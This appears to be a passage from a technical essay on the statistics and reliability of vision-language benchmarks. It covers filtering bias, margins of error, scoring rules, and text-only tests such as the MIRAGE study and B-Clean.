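An equally good fifth model that had no part in the filtering would still score 80%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the selection. In practice the difference would be smaller, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Models' answers also vary between runs, so a filter model may correctly answer a question that it failed during the selection.

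WorldBench's filter changed as new models came out:

| Questions | Models used as filters |
|---|---|
| 321 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL-Plus |
| 352 | the same three and Seed 1.6 |
| 779 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Seed 1.6 |
| 542 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, Kimi K2.5 |

(These add up to 1,994, six fewer than the total.)

If every selected question is one that at least one of four filter models got wrong, those models' average accuracy during filtering can't exceed 75%. With three models, the limit is 67%. Yin and colleagues report that no model scores above 75% in any domain, which is less surprising for the filter models because of this limit.

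The ceiling doesn't explain all of WorldBench's difficulty. The four newest filter models averaged only about 55% on the whole benchmark, even though older models had filtered most of its questions. The filtering also didn't clearly decide the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 64.0% even though it was used to filter 542 questions, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, which were never used as filters, scored about 53% to 54%. Yin and colleagues mark the filter models in their results but don't give separate scores for the four groups of questions, which would show the size of the bias more directly. They also call the questions intuitive for people but don't report a human score.

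### How the filter concentrates wrong keys

A filter that looks for failures collects wrong keys along with hard questions.

Take 1,000 items, of which 5% have a wrong key. Suppose that the filter model answers 90% of the sound items correctly and never matches a wrong key. It fails 95 of the 950 sound items and all 50 of the others. If the builders keep only its failures, the share with a wrong key is

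50 / (95 + 50) ≈ 34%.

In general, if e is the share of wrong keys in the pool and a is the filter model's accuracy on sound items, the share after filtering is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

The share of wrong answer keys among the kept items rises as the filter model improves. It would be about 10% with a model that answers only half of the sound items correctly, and 72% with one that answers 98% of them correctly. Using the best available model to find the hardest questions could therefore produce a test in which most items have wrong answer keys.

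The share of wrong keys among the kept items also depends on how the filter combines several models. Suppose that four models are each 90% accurate on sound items, make independent mistakes and never match a wrong key. If the filter keeps items that at least one model fails, as WorldBench does, 13% of the kept items have wrong keys. If it keeps only items that all four fail, the share is nearly 100%, because the four would almost never all fail the same sound item. Real models share many weaknesses, which moves both figures toward the 34% expected with a single model. WorldBench's rule is therefore much safer than keeping only what every model fails. However, its repeated revisions add a risk, because each new wording can make a question ambiguous, and ambiguous questions easily pass the filter.

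The most direct remedy is to recheck the kept items, which in the example means 145 items instead of 1,000. If the reviewers find nine out of ten wrong keys and remove those items, 5 wrong keys remain among 100 items, the same 5% share as before filtering. The reviewers should answer each question before they see the key. Cleaning the pool before filtering also helps. Reducing the initial share of wrong keys from 5% to 1% lowers the share after filtering from 34% to 9%.

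Yin and colleagues reviewed all their questions by hand several times. They also asked outside volunteers to look for problems in 100 random questions, turned the volunteers' findings into general rules, and had Claude Code apply the rules to the whole benchmark. They made only the suggested changes they agreed with. This is more checking than many benchmarks get, but the paper doesn't estimate how many errors remain.

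Builders can address the bias against the models used to filter tasks by leaving those models out of the ranking, or by publishing results for an unfiltered random sample alongside the main score. Humanity's Sixth Sense avoids the problem because people alone wrote and selected the tasks. The best model tested still fails almost half of them, so a benchmark can be hard for current models without filtering out the tasks they already get right.

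### Scores since release

The best-known result from MME-RealWorld, that no model reached 60%, dates from 2024 and no longer describes the best models. Vohra and Xu's photo experiment gives a lower limit for current ones. Of its 601 questions, 260 came from the remote sensing and monitoring parts of MME-RealWorld Lite, and GPT-6.1 Sol's overall score of 83.7% with tiles leaves 98 mistakes. Even if all 98 were on the MME-RealWorld questions, its accuracy on those would be

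(260 − 98) / 260 ≈ 62%.

The true figure is probably higher, since some of the mistakes must have been on the other two benchmarks. In the first results for the Lite version, none of six models scored above 51% in either domain. Some of the improvement comes from the tiles. Without them, the best overall score was 72.4%, which is too low to prove anything by the same calculation.

The table below adds the results of Bayesian Visual Search on the other two benchmarks. These results come from one fairly small model, so larger models may score higher.

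| Benchmark | Model | Whole image | With search or tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME-RealWorld, English (2024) | Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | not comparable |
| MME-RealWorld Lite, remote sensing and monitoring (2026) | GPT-6.1 Sol | not given separately | at least 62% |
| V\*Bench (2026) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| HR-Bench 4K (2026) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| HR-Bench 8K (2026) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.8% | 79.5% |

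V\*Bench is close to saturation, where top scores are so high and close together that a benchmark no longer separates models. Li and Peng put its best score at 90%, without naming the model or the setting. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 93.2% with search, getting 13 of 191 questions wrong. InternVL3.5-8B comes within three questions of it using the same search method, a difference that a few errors in the answer key could explain. V\*Bench still clearly separates the two models only when they are tested on whole images.

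HR-Bench is nearly saturated only in the half that asks about single objects. With search, Qwen3-VL-8B misses few of these questions on 8K images but more than a third of the questions about several objects.

It is less clear how close the best models are to the maximum score on MME-RealWorld. The top score on two of its hardest domains is at least 62%, which is above the old ceiling. Across all the questions in the photo experiment, the best OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models scored within a point of one another once they could look closely at the photos, but all three still missed about one question in six.

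A benchmark can also be too hard to separate models. In DiCoBench's most difficult subtask, models must find two objects that belong together, such as a lock in one image and a key in the other. All 11 open models scored exactly 20.0%, because they nearly always answered that the images had nothing in common. People scored 97.4%, so the subtask does reveal a weakness in these models.

Items are most useful for ranking models when some models pass them and others fail. Humanity's Sixth Sense currently has many such items, with scores from 21% to 55%. WorldBench's scores range from 35% to 64%, but its greater difficulty hasn't much changed how models compare. For the open models that Yin and colleagues ran themselves, WorldBench scores had an average correlation of 0.94 with scores on three other benchmarks (1 would be a perfect linear match).

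A benchmark's scores may not stay in a useful range for long. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, OpenAI's Sol rose from 31.2% to 46.6% between versions 6 and 6.1, and Anthropic's Opus rose from 30.5% to 44.6% between versions 5 and 5.5. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months.

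## Scoring rules and margins of error

Zhang and colleagues argue that benchmarks with few questions give unstable scores, and they offer the size of MME-RealWorld as a remedy. They are right about one kind of error, the luck of which questions a benchmark happens to contain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. Another draw would give a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much such scores typically vary:

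SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of items. In about 95% of draws, the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the model's accuracy on the whole pool. That distance is the margin of error. For a model that gets 85% on V\*Bench, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 191), or about 2.6 points, and the margin is about 5 points either way.

| Test | Items | Accuracy | Margin of error |
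|---|---|---|---|
| One subtask | 100 | 50% | 9.8 points |
| V\*Bench | 191 | 85% | 5.1 points |
| MMStar | 1,500 | 50% | 2.5 points |
| A benchmark of 10,000 items | 10,000 | 55% | 1.0 point |
| MME-RealWorld, English | 23,599 | 55% | 0.6 points |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many. Zhang and colleagues consider benchmarks with fewer than 10,000 items too small. Going from 10,000 to 23,599 items narrows the margin by less than half a percentage point. The extra items matter more for results on individual domains and subtasks, where MME-RealWorld often has relatively few items.

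The formula is also least reliable on small sets of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracy. With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails worst when scores are near 0 or 100%. On MME-RealWorld's 108 questions about the attributes of people in monitoring images, TextMonkey got none right, so the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. InternLM-XComposer2.5 got one right, and its interval runs from −0.9% to 2.7%.

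Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among other methods:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This gives 0 to 3.4% for TextMonkey and 0.2 to 5.1% for InternLM-XComposer2.5.

These intervals do not account for wrong answer keys. If 2% of the keys were wrong and a model never matched them, a true accuracy of 55% would be measured as 53.9%, a loss of 1.1 points and almost twice the sampling margin of the English set. Ten times as many items would shrink the margin to 0.2 points, but the loss would stay at 1.1 if the new items had the same share of wrong keys. Collecting more images in the same way would not remove biases in how they were chosen either. The pool in Miller's argument can only be the questions that this team would have written by the same method, so we can infer little from a margin of 0.6 points about accuracy on other people's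 photographs.

### Several questions about one image

The formula assumes that each item is a separate draw, but the English set has about two items per image. If an image is blurred or unusually crowded, a model will probably do badly on all the questions about it, so the second question adds less information than a question about a new image would. The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

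where m is the number of questions per image and r is the correlation between a model's results on questions about the same image. Take 100 images with five questions each and a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 500 questions are worth about 167 independent ones, and the margin is √3, or 1.7, times as wide as the simple formula suggests.

Nobody seems to have published r for MME-RealWorld. For text benchmarks, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one on DROP (9,622 questions about 588 passages) but only 10% larger on RACE-H (3,498 questions about 1,045 passages). If all passages in a benchmark had the same number of questions, these results would imply an r of roughly 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H.

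Even with r = 1, where every question after the first about an image adds no information, the margin for MME-RealWorld's English set would grow only from 0.6 to about 0.9 points. XLRS-Bench has about 23 multiple-choice questions per image. With a correlation of 0.1 between questions about the same image, its 32,389 questions would give about as much precision as 10,000 independent ones, while MME-RealWorld's 23,599 would give about as much as 21,000. The number of images can therefore matter more than the number of questions. Combining the two language versions of MME-RealWorld creates more clusters of related questions, because 2,598 of the Chinese items are translations of English ones.

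### Comparing two models

If two models answer the same items, a comparison item by item is more precise than a comparison of their two scores. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Suppose that model A alone is right on b items and model B alone on c. Then A's lead is (b − c)/n, and the standard error of the lead is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With Bayesian Visual Search, Qwen3-VL-8B beat InternVL3.5-8B on V\*Bench by three questions, or 1.6 points. If Qwen alone was right on 11 questions and InternVL alone on 8, the margin of error for the lead is 4.5 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 5.3. The lead would be most convincing if Qwen correctly answered every question that InternVL did, plus three more. Even then, if two equally good models disagreed on three questions, one of them would be right on all three a quarter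 of the time.

A benchmark's builders can work out in advance how many items they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ between two models, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

items, where v is the variance of the difference between the models' results on a single item. Miller's example puts v at 1/9 and concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items. This contains a slip, since the assumptions in the example (two scores with a variance of 1/12 each and a correlation of 0.5) make v equal to 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730.

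The more important assumption is that the evaluator knows each model's exact probability of answering each question correctly. On MME-RealWorld a model usually gives one answer per question, and the randomness of that answer adds to v. With Miller's figure of 1/6 per model for this randomness, v rises to 5/12 and the number of items required rises to about 3,600. The English set easily exceeds that, which justifies its size better than the margin of error on a single score does. A small benchmark can partly compensate by asking each question several times. On a test of 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.

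### Two averages, two rankings

Zhang and colleagues report two averages. The weighted average counts every item equally:

Avg = Σ (accuracy on subtask t × number of items in t) / total number of items.

The unweighted average, which they call Avg-C, counts every group equally, however few items it has:

Avg-C = Σ (accuracy on group t) / number of groups.

The groups are subtasks in the results for a single domain. The published figures confirm that they are domains in the overall results. The choice between the averages can reverse a ranking. For example, it reversed the order of two 2024 models, both now long out of date, on the English perception questions.

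| Domain | Items | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | InternLM-XComposer2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the wild | 5,740 | 72.47% | 69.25% |
| Diagrams and tables | 5,433 | 67.44% | 63.92% |
| Remote sensing | 3,738 | 25.74% | 36.12% |
| Driving | 3,660 | 40.77% | 33.63% |
| Monitoring | 2,196 | 32.19% | 39.48% |
| Weighted average | 20,767 | 52.90% | 52.47% |
| Unweighted average | 20,767 | 47.72% | 48.48% |

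Claude did better on text, diagrams and tables, which make up 54% of the items but only 40% of the unweighted average. InternLM did better on monitoring, which makes up 11% of the items but 20% of the unweighted average. Neither average is the correct one, because the weighted average depends on how many questions the annotators happened to write in each domain, and the unweighted average gives satellite images and shop signs equal weight, which few users would.

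Both leads are also smaller than the margin of error for the difference between the models, which is about 1 point assuming the scores are independent. An item-by-item comparison would narrow that margin, but Claude's weighted lead of 0.43 points would be significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 10% of the items. That is unlikely for models with such different strengths. InternLM's lead of 10.4 points in the remote sensing domain is solid, however, with a margin of error of only about 2 points.

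Copying errors can distort results more than either sampling or weighting. In the Chinese reasoning results, Qwen2-VL has the highest unweighted average, 50.36%. That average uses a monitoring score of 57.00%, but in the detailed results the monitoring score is 33.89%, and 57.00% is the score for just one of its three subtasks. With the lower score, the average falls to 44.6% and Qwen2-VL drops to fourth place. The weighted average is correct. Claude's scores on two Chinese text-reasoning subtasks also look like a copying error, because they match its scores on perceiving diagrams and tables to two decimal places.

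### From a reply to a point

The abstention option, E, is the right answer to at most 5% of the questions, but nearly all the models Zhang and colleagues compared chose it far more often. Almost half of GPT-4o's wrong answers were abstentions (8,019 of 16,747). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to find the objects in question. Some of the abstentions may instead reflect caution, because E is the closest option to "not sure".

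How much this caution lowers a model's score depends on the domain. The published percentages imply that E is correct for only 14 of the 3,738 remote sensing items. The last column below estimates what each model would have scored if it had guessed at random among the other four options whenever it chose E.

| Model | Times it chose E | Times E was right | Score | Score with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
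| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,759 | 10 | 25.7% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 1,500 | 7 | 28.9% | 38.7% |
| InternVL-2 | 418 | 3 | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| SliME-8B | 198 | 1 | 42.3% | 43.6% |

If GPT-4o had guessed blindly instead of choosing E, it would have trailed InternVL-2 by 3.3 points rather than 10.4, without any improvement in its perception. In monitoring, by contrast, E is correct for about 292 of the 2,694 items. GPT-4o chose it 1,138 times there and was right 275 times, slightly more often than if it had guessed among the other options, so the habit did not lower its score in that domain. A cautious answer may be more useful to a user than a guess, but the scoring rule gives no credit for caution.

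Refusals have a similar effect. The closed models sometimes declined to answer because their providers' filters treated a question as private or harmful. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Among the text-reading subtasks, GPT-4o and Claude did worst on contact information and identity information (such as license plates and ID cards), while Qwen2-VL did best on these two. Refusals would explain this pattern, although Gemini 1.5 Pro, also closed, did best on them too.

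Compressing an image for upload affects every question about that image. Since the providers set different size limits, Claude may have received a worse copy of a satellite image than GPT-4o did, while an open model may have received the original. Some of Claude's 1,759 abstentions may therefore have been accurate reports that the object was no longer visible. To separate the effect of compression from that of Claude's caution, testers would have to give all the models the same compressed images.

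Smaller models can be strongly biased toward the first option. For the model Monkey, 43% of all wrong answers were A. This bias has little effect on the average score if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, but it raises the score if A is correct more often than the other options and lowers it if A is correct less often. Asking each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, would reveal the bias.

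Finally, the scoring program may be unable to read a reply. Some open models wrote long analyses instead of a single letter, occasionally until they reached the maximum length. TextMonkey got only 11 of 500 reasoning questions about diagrams and tables right (2.2%). Random guessing would get about 100 right, so the program probably couldn't read many of TextMonkey's replies, or the model rarely chose an answer.

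The rule for reading replies matters even more when questions have no answer options. Zhang and colleagues removed the options from a sample of questions and asked for a word or short phrase. When a reply had to match the answer key exactly, GPT-4o scored 22.8% on perception and 15.1% on reasoning. When GPT-4o judged whether the reply and the key meant the same thing, the scores rose to 33.1% and 33.0%. The second rule is fairer to correct answers worded differently from the key, but it relies on a model's judgment, and here GPT-4o was grading its own replies.

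### The Lite subset

MME-RealWorld-Lite has a target of 50 items per subtask and takes much less compute to run than the full benchmark. It has 1,919 items, 1,169 on perception and 750 on reasoning. Fifty items from each of the 43 subtasks would make 2,150, so some subtasks must have contributed fewer.

At an accuracy of 47%, the margin of error on Lite is 2.2 points, about three and a half times that of the full English set. For a subtask with 50 items it is about 14 points, too wide for most comparisons. In the first results, LLaVA-OneVision scored 48.5%, InternVL-2.5 47.1%, Qwen2-VL 46.7% and GPT-4o 46.4%. The gap between Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o is about six questions, and even the gap between the highest and lowest scores is within the margin of error for the difference between two independent scores. Lite also gives small subtasks almost the same weight as large ones, so its overall score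 resembles an unweighted average and doesn't estimate the full benchmark's weighted score.

Lite can still detect large effects. Zhang and colleagues used a sample of this size to test whether models do better when they reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o's score on the reasoning questions rose from 42.1% to 49.3%, more than the 5-point margin of error for such a difference. Zhang and colleagues also describe a decline in GPT-4o-mini's perception score, from 38.8% to 36.7%, but that drop is within the margin of about 4 points and could easily be chance.

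Results become less precise when researchers divide the subset again. To test MuSEAgent, Wang and colleagues scored models on only half of each benchmark: 960 items from Lite, 96 from V\*Bench and 100 from HR-Bench. Their result tables have no error bars. With Qwen3-VL-32B, MuSEAgent scored 43.1% on the Lite half, and the best competing method scored 41.6%. The difference is 15 questions, or about 1.5 points, with a margin of error of up to 4.4 points. On V\*Bench, they also compared rules for choosing which past experiences to keep in the agent's memory, and the best rule beat the next by seven questions. Their headline average gives each benchmark equal weight, so one question from V\*Bench counts as much as ten from Lite.

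## Answering correctly without seeing the image

A model can score well on a vision benchmark without seeing well, because some questions can be answered without the image. Testers usually check for this with a text-only test, asking the same questions with the images removed. If a model still does much better than chance, it must be getting many answers from the text or from memory.

### Clues in the text

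Models can answer some benchmark questions from common knowledge, without seeing the image. In *ZoomGain*, Shen, He and colleagues (2026) gave two small Qwen models questions from existing benchmarks without the image or the answer options. Both models correctly answered "silver" when a V\*Bench question asked for the color of a lock. They also named Mickey Mouse as the cartoon character on a clock. When an HR-Bench question asked who founded the company that makes a white adapter in the photo, they guessed Steve Jobs. These examples are hand-picked, so they show that such questions exist but not how common they are.

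The wording of a question can also help a model guess the answer. Dang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs*, describe a question about the color of a plane, to which the answer was white. They replaced "plane" with "main object", which makes white a less obvious guess. In multiple-choice questions, the options alone may be enough to guess from. In the HOP INN question, for example, the three wrong phone numbers resemble the correct one more than they resemble one another.

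Other clues only show up across many questions, so people reading one question at a time will miss them. For example, "yes" might be right more often for one kind of question, or the correct option might tend to be longer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MMEVALPRO*, judged that only 3% of the questions in MMMU, a test of expert knowledge, could be answered without the image. Yet GPT-4o answered 46% of their MMMU sample correctly from the text alone, compared with 26% for random guessing. Obvious giveaways explain little of that difference, so the rest must come from subtler clues, educated guesses or leaked test data.

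### The MIRAGE study

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks. Three cover medicine and biology: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions). MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME ask about videos. Each model answered the questions with the images, then again with the same prompts but no images. The study's main measure is

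mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

The name refers to models' tendency to describe images they weren't given. When Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about nonexistent images, the models they tested answered confidently more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, "BYR 3342", and counted exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. GPT-5 judged which answers were confident, and such automatic judges can be wrong. Human checks showed that the two judges in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) overestimated the rate of similar behavior. But the behavior is clearly common, as Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found rates of 57 to 75%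 in 14 models in *Detect Before You Leap*.

The mirage score makes the problem look worse than it is because it gives credit for luck. The 430 VQA-RAD questions in the study all ask for a yes or a no. If a model scored 75% on them with images, tossing a coin would "keep" 50/75, or 67%, of that accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 got 47.9% without images and 76.0% with them, a mirage score of 63%. The study used four-option questions, so guessing gives about 25%. Subtracting this from both scores gives

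(47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) ≈ 45%.

That is still a lot, especially as the builders of MMMU-Pro had already tried to remove questions that text-only models could answer.

Asadi and colleagues also write that a model's accuracy without images was always greater than the improvement from adding them, but two of their own results are exceptions. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32.1% of questions correctly without images (335 of 1,042) and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, the images also added slightly more than half of the model's score.

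Some benchmarks are harder to answer without the image. Removing it lowered six open models' scores by 34 to 61 points on the original questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026). On the 960 items of *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6 Luna's score fell from 88.4% to 54.3% without the image.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. Without the X-rays, the model did better on new test questions than all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

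The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it probably didn't memorize the test. It must have learned which answers usually go with which kinds of question. The radiologists presumably hadn't practiced on the benchmark in this way. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA's questions contain clues to the answers, but it doesn't show how much the leading models used them.

Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models learn the patterns of public datasets during training. The prompts in their main experiment named the benchmark in all six cases, so a text-only test without the name might give lower scores.

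### Why telling a model to guess finds fewer clues

Benchmark builders often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, and it scored lower on all of them with this instruction than when they left out the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2. If the two prompts worked equally well, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

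A benchmark builder who uses only the guessing prompt will therefore miss some questions that models can answer without the image. The reason for the difference is less clear. Asadi and colleagues think that a model behaving as if it had an image draws on patterns it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. But their guessing prompt also asked the model to write down its reason, so the prompts differed in more than one way.

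Refusals to answer can lower a model's text-only score. According to *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), the Video-MME team reported an accuracy below 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro without the video, while a new test of the same model gave 41.4%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the lower score probably reflects refusals.

### Removing the giveaways with B-Clean

B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' method for cleaning an existing benchmark. All the models in a comparison first answer every question without images. The evaluators then remove each question that at least one model got right, and test the models with images on the rest. They can also train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, then remove any remaining questions it answers correctly. Asadi and colleagues skipped this step.

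On MMMU-Pro, B-Clean removed 1,302 of 1,730 questions and left 428.

| Model | Correct without images | Score on all 1,730 | Score on remaining 428 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 829 | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 858 | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 772 | 81.0% | 72.8% |

Many of the removed questions were probably sound. Three models guessing independently among five options would between them get

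1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of the questions right by luck. That figure fits MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options. With MMMU-Pro's four options it rises to 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. B-Clean would therefore remove about 1,000 of the 1,730 questions even if none of them contained a clue.

A rough calculation suggests that more than half of the questions B-Clean removed could be sound. The three models averaged 47.4% without images, about what they would score if they could reliably answer 30% of the questions and guessed the rest. If that 30% were the same for all three, B-Clean would remove those 519 questions and about 700 others because of lucky guesses. The total of 1,219 is fairly close to the 1,302 it removed. This is only an illustration, because real models' guesses are not independent and the questions they can reliably answer differ.

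Removing so many questions makes the comparison less precise. Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 on the cleaned MMMU-Pro, but by only five questions, and each score has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Chance is less likely to explain why GPT-5.1 lost its 8-point lead.

On the 240 questions left in the cleaned MicroVQA, the three models scored 15.4%, 22.1% and 23.2% with images, while guessing would score about 20%. B-Clean keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. A model that can't interpret the image may repeat its wrong answer and score below chance. Like other filters that keep the questions models get wrong, B-Clean also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If 5% of MicroVQA's keys were wrong, and each model matched them one time in five without the image, questions with wrong keys would make up about 11% of the cleaned version.

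Evaluators could better separate luck from knowledge by asking a model each question ten times without the image, with the options in a different order each time, and removing the question only if the model is right at least seven times. A model that picks at random among four options would be right that often on about 0.35% of the questions.

When Shen and colleagues built their own benchmark of small details, they had three models answer each question ten times without the image or any answer options. They rejected a question only if every model was right at least three times. This rule rarely removes a good question, but it keeps one that two models always answer correctly without the image, as long as the third is right no more than twice.

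### Text-only scores on high-resolution benchmarks

The MIRAGE study didn't include MME-RealWorld, V\*Bench or HR-Bench. Its six benchmarks rely heavily on knowledge, and a written medical history may legitimately point to the diagnosis. The text of a question about a small sign in a photo should reveal much less of the answer, so we can't assume the 70 to 80% figure applies to tests of fine detail.

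Dang and colleagues ran a text-only test on part of MME-RealWorld, the 3,738 remote sensing questions.

| Model without images | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 1,167 | 31.2% |
| GPT-5 | 839 | 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 605 | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 564 | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 2.0% |

Llama3-8B, a small language model, did better without images than GPT-4o (28.9%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (25.7%) did with them in 2024. This only weakly supports Dang and colleagues' conclusion that a substantial part of these questions can be answered without the image. The abstention option is almost never correct in this domain, so random guessing among the other four gives about 25%, and Llama3-8B scored only 6 points higher. The difference is too large to be sampling error, but it could arise if the model tends to pick a letter that happens to be correct more often.

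The other models' scores don't show that the correct answers are hard to guess. Without an image, the abstention option is the sensible choice, and GPT-4o probably chose it or refused to answer nearly every time. A useful text-only test of MME-RealWorld would leave out that option and make the model choose among the other four.

These results also show that a mirage score can be misleading when accuracy is low. The best model in 2024, Qwen2-VL, got 44.8% on the same questions with images. Llama3-8B's blind score is 70% of that, which looks as bad as the MIRAGE results, but random guessing alone would get 56% of Qwen2-VL's score.

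The problem is much clearer in XLRS-Bench, the benchmark of very large aerial and satellite images. Dang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on it with and without images, and compared two Qwen models.

| Questions | GPT-4o with images | GPT-4o without | Qwen2.5-VL-7B with images | Qwen3-8B without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies | 73.0% | 74.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Reasoning about existence and counts | 73.0% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
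| Planning a route | 35.0% | 55.0% | 27.0% | 43.0% |
| All reasoning | 45.2% | 52.6% | 50.1% | 51.6% |
| All perception | 28.1% | 26.0% | 44.6% | 30.6% |

GPT-4o scored higher on the reasoning questions without the images than with them. The high scores on anomaly questions may therefore be due more to the text than to these questions needing little local detail. On the perception questions, the images helped GPT-4o little, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 14 points higher with images than the text-only Qwen3-8B did without them. The two Qwen models differ in other ways too, so this gap is only a rough measure of what the images add.

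No text-only scores seem to have been published for the other four domains of MME-RealWorld. The evidence on V\*Bench is indirect. *Clipstral* (2026) turned the V\*Bench questions into sets of captions and had models choose the one that matches the image. The models scored close to chance when a plain gray square replaced the photo. These were embedding models, which measure how well a text fits an image and don't reason. A chat model might do better on the original questions without the image, as the examples of the lock and the clock suggest.

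### Which details a model can guess

A phone number should be very hard to guess, because the question "What is the phone number of this inn?" doesn't make any set of final digits more likely than another. The same is true of most names on signs and figures in financial tables, unless the model has seen the image before or the distractors reveal the answer. Qwen2-VL's 81% on reading text in photographs is therefore probably good evidence of perception, though a text-only test would make it more convincing.

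Colors are easier to guess because objects have typical ones. LRS-VQA, another benchmark of large aerial and satellite images, can be used to test this without answer options. Without the images, GPT-4 correctly answered 31.0% of its color questions and 44.6% of its shape questions, but none of its counting questions. Answer options make counts easier to guess because a model can rule out implausible numbers. Some questions also only ask whether any objects of a certain kind are present.

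Traffic behavior may be the most predictable of all. Most cars continue in their lane, and a driver approaching a red light normally slows down. A model could use these patterns to answer many questions about driving without the image. There is no direct test of this for MME-RealWorld, but *SurgCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about surgery. A model trained on such questions identified the surgeon's action correctly 79.4% of the time with the image and 72.6% without it. Scores without the image were much lower on questions that combined several facts, at about 6 to 11%.

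Removing every guessable question from a perception test would create a new bias. If models tend to guess that a car is white, the test would lose its white cars and keep the orange ones, though people need models to recognize both. A benchmark can keep common cases and make a fixed guess less useful by rewriting questions, as Dang and colleagues did with the plane, or by balancing the colors across the benchmark.

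Rewriting questions also has its limits. Dang and colleagues revised their benchmark, RSHR-Bench, over several rounds to make it harder to answer without images. Qwen3-8B still answered 32.0% of the perception questions correctly without them, more than GPT-4o did with them (30.2%). Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence of how much models rely on shortcuts or how well they perceive images.

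### Linked questions and internal signals

A text-only test shows that a model can answer without the image, but not whether it ignored the image when it had one. In 2024, Huang and colleagues addressed this by having people add two linked questions to each of 2,138 questions from three benchmarks, including MMMU. One checks whether the model perceives the relevant part of the image, and the other whether it has the necessary knowledge. In a geometry problem, for example, the perception question might ask which angle the figure shows. A model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly, and they call the resulting score genuine accuracy.

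| Results on the MMMU questions | Original question | All three correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with images | 54.9% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o without images | 46.1% | 8.7% |
| Graduate students | 49.2% | 38.1% |

On the original questions, GPT-4o seemed to do better than the students and lost only 9 points without the images. When each question was linked to two others and all three answers had to be right, the students did better and GPT-4o without images fell to 8.7%. Some of this drop occurred because it is rare to guess all three correctly, which random guessing did about 2% of the time. A person who understood the problem can also lose the point through a slip on one of the added questions.

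The same idea could work for large photographs. A question about a phone number could come with another about the color of the sign it appears on, or the word printed above it. A model that had found the right spot should be able to answer both. But writing and checking these extra questions would add to the labor that already limits manual annotation.

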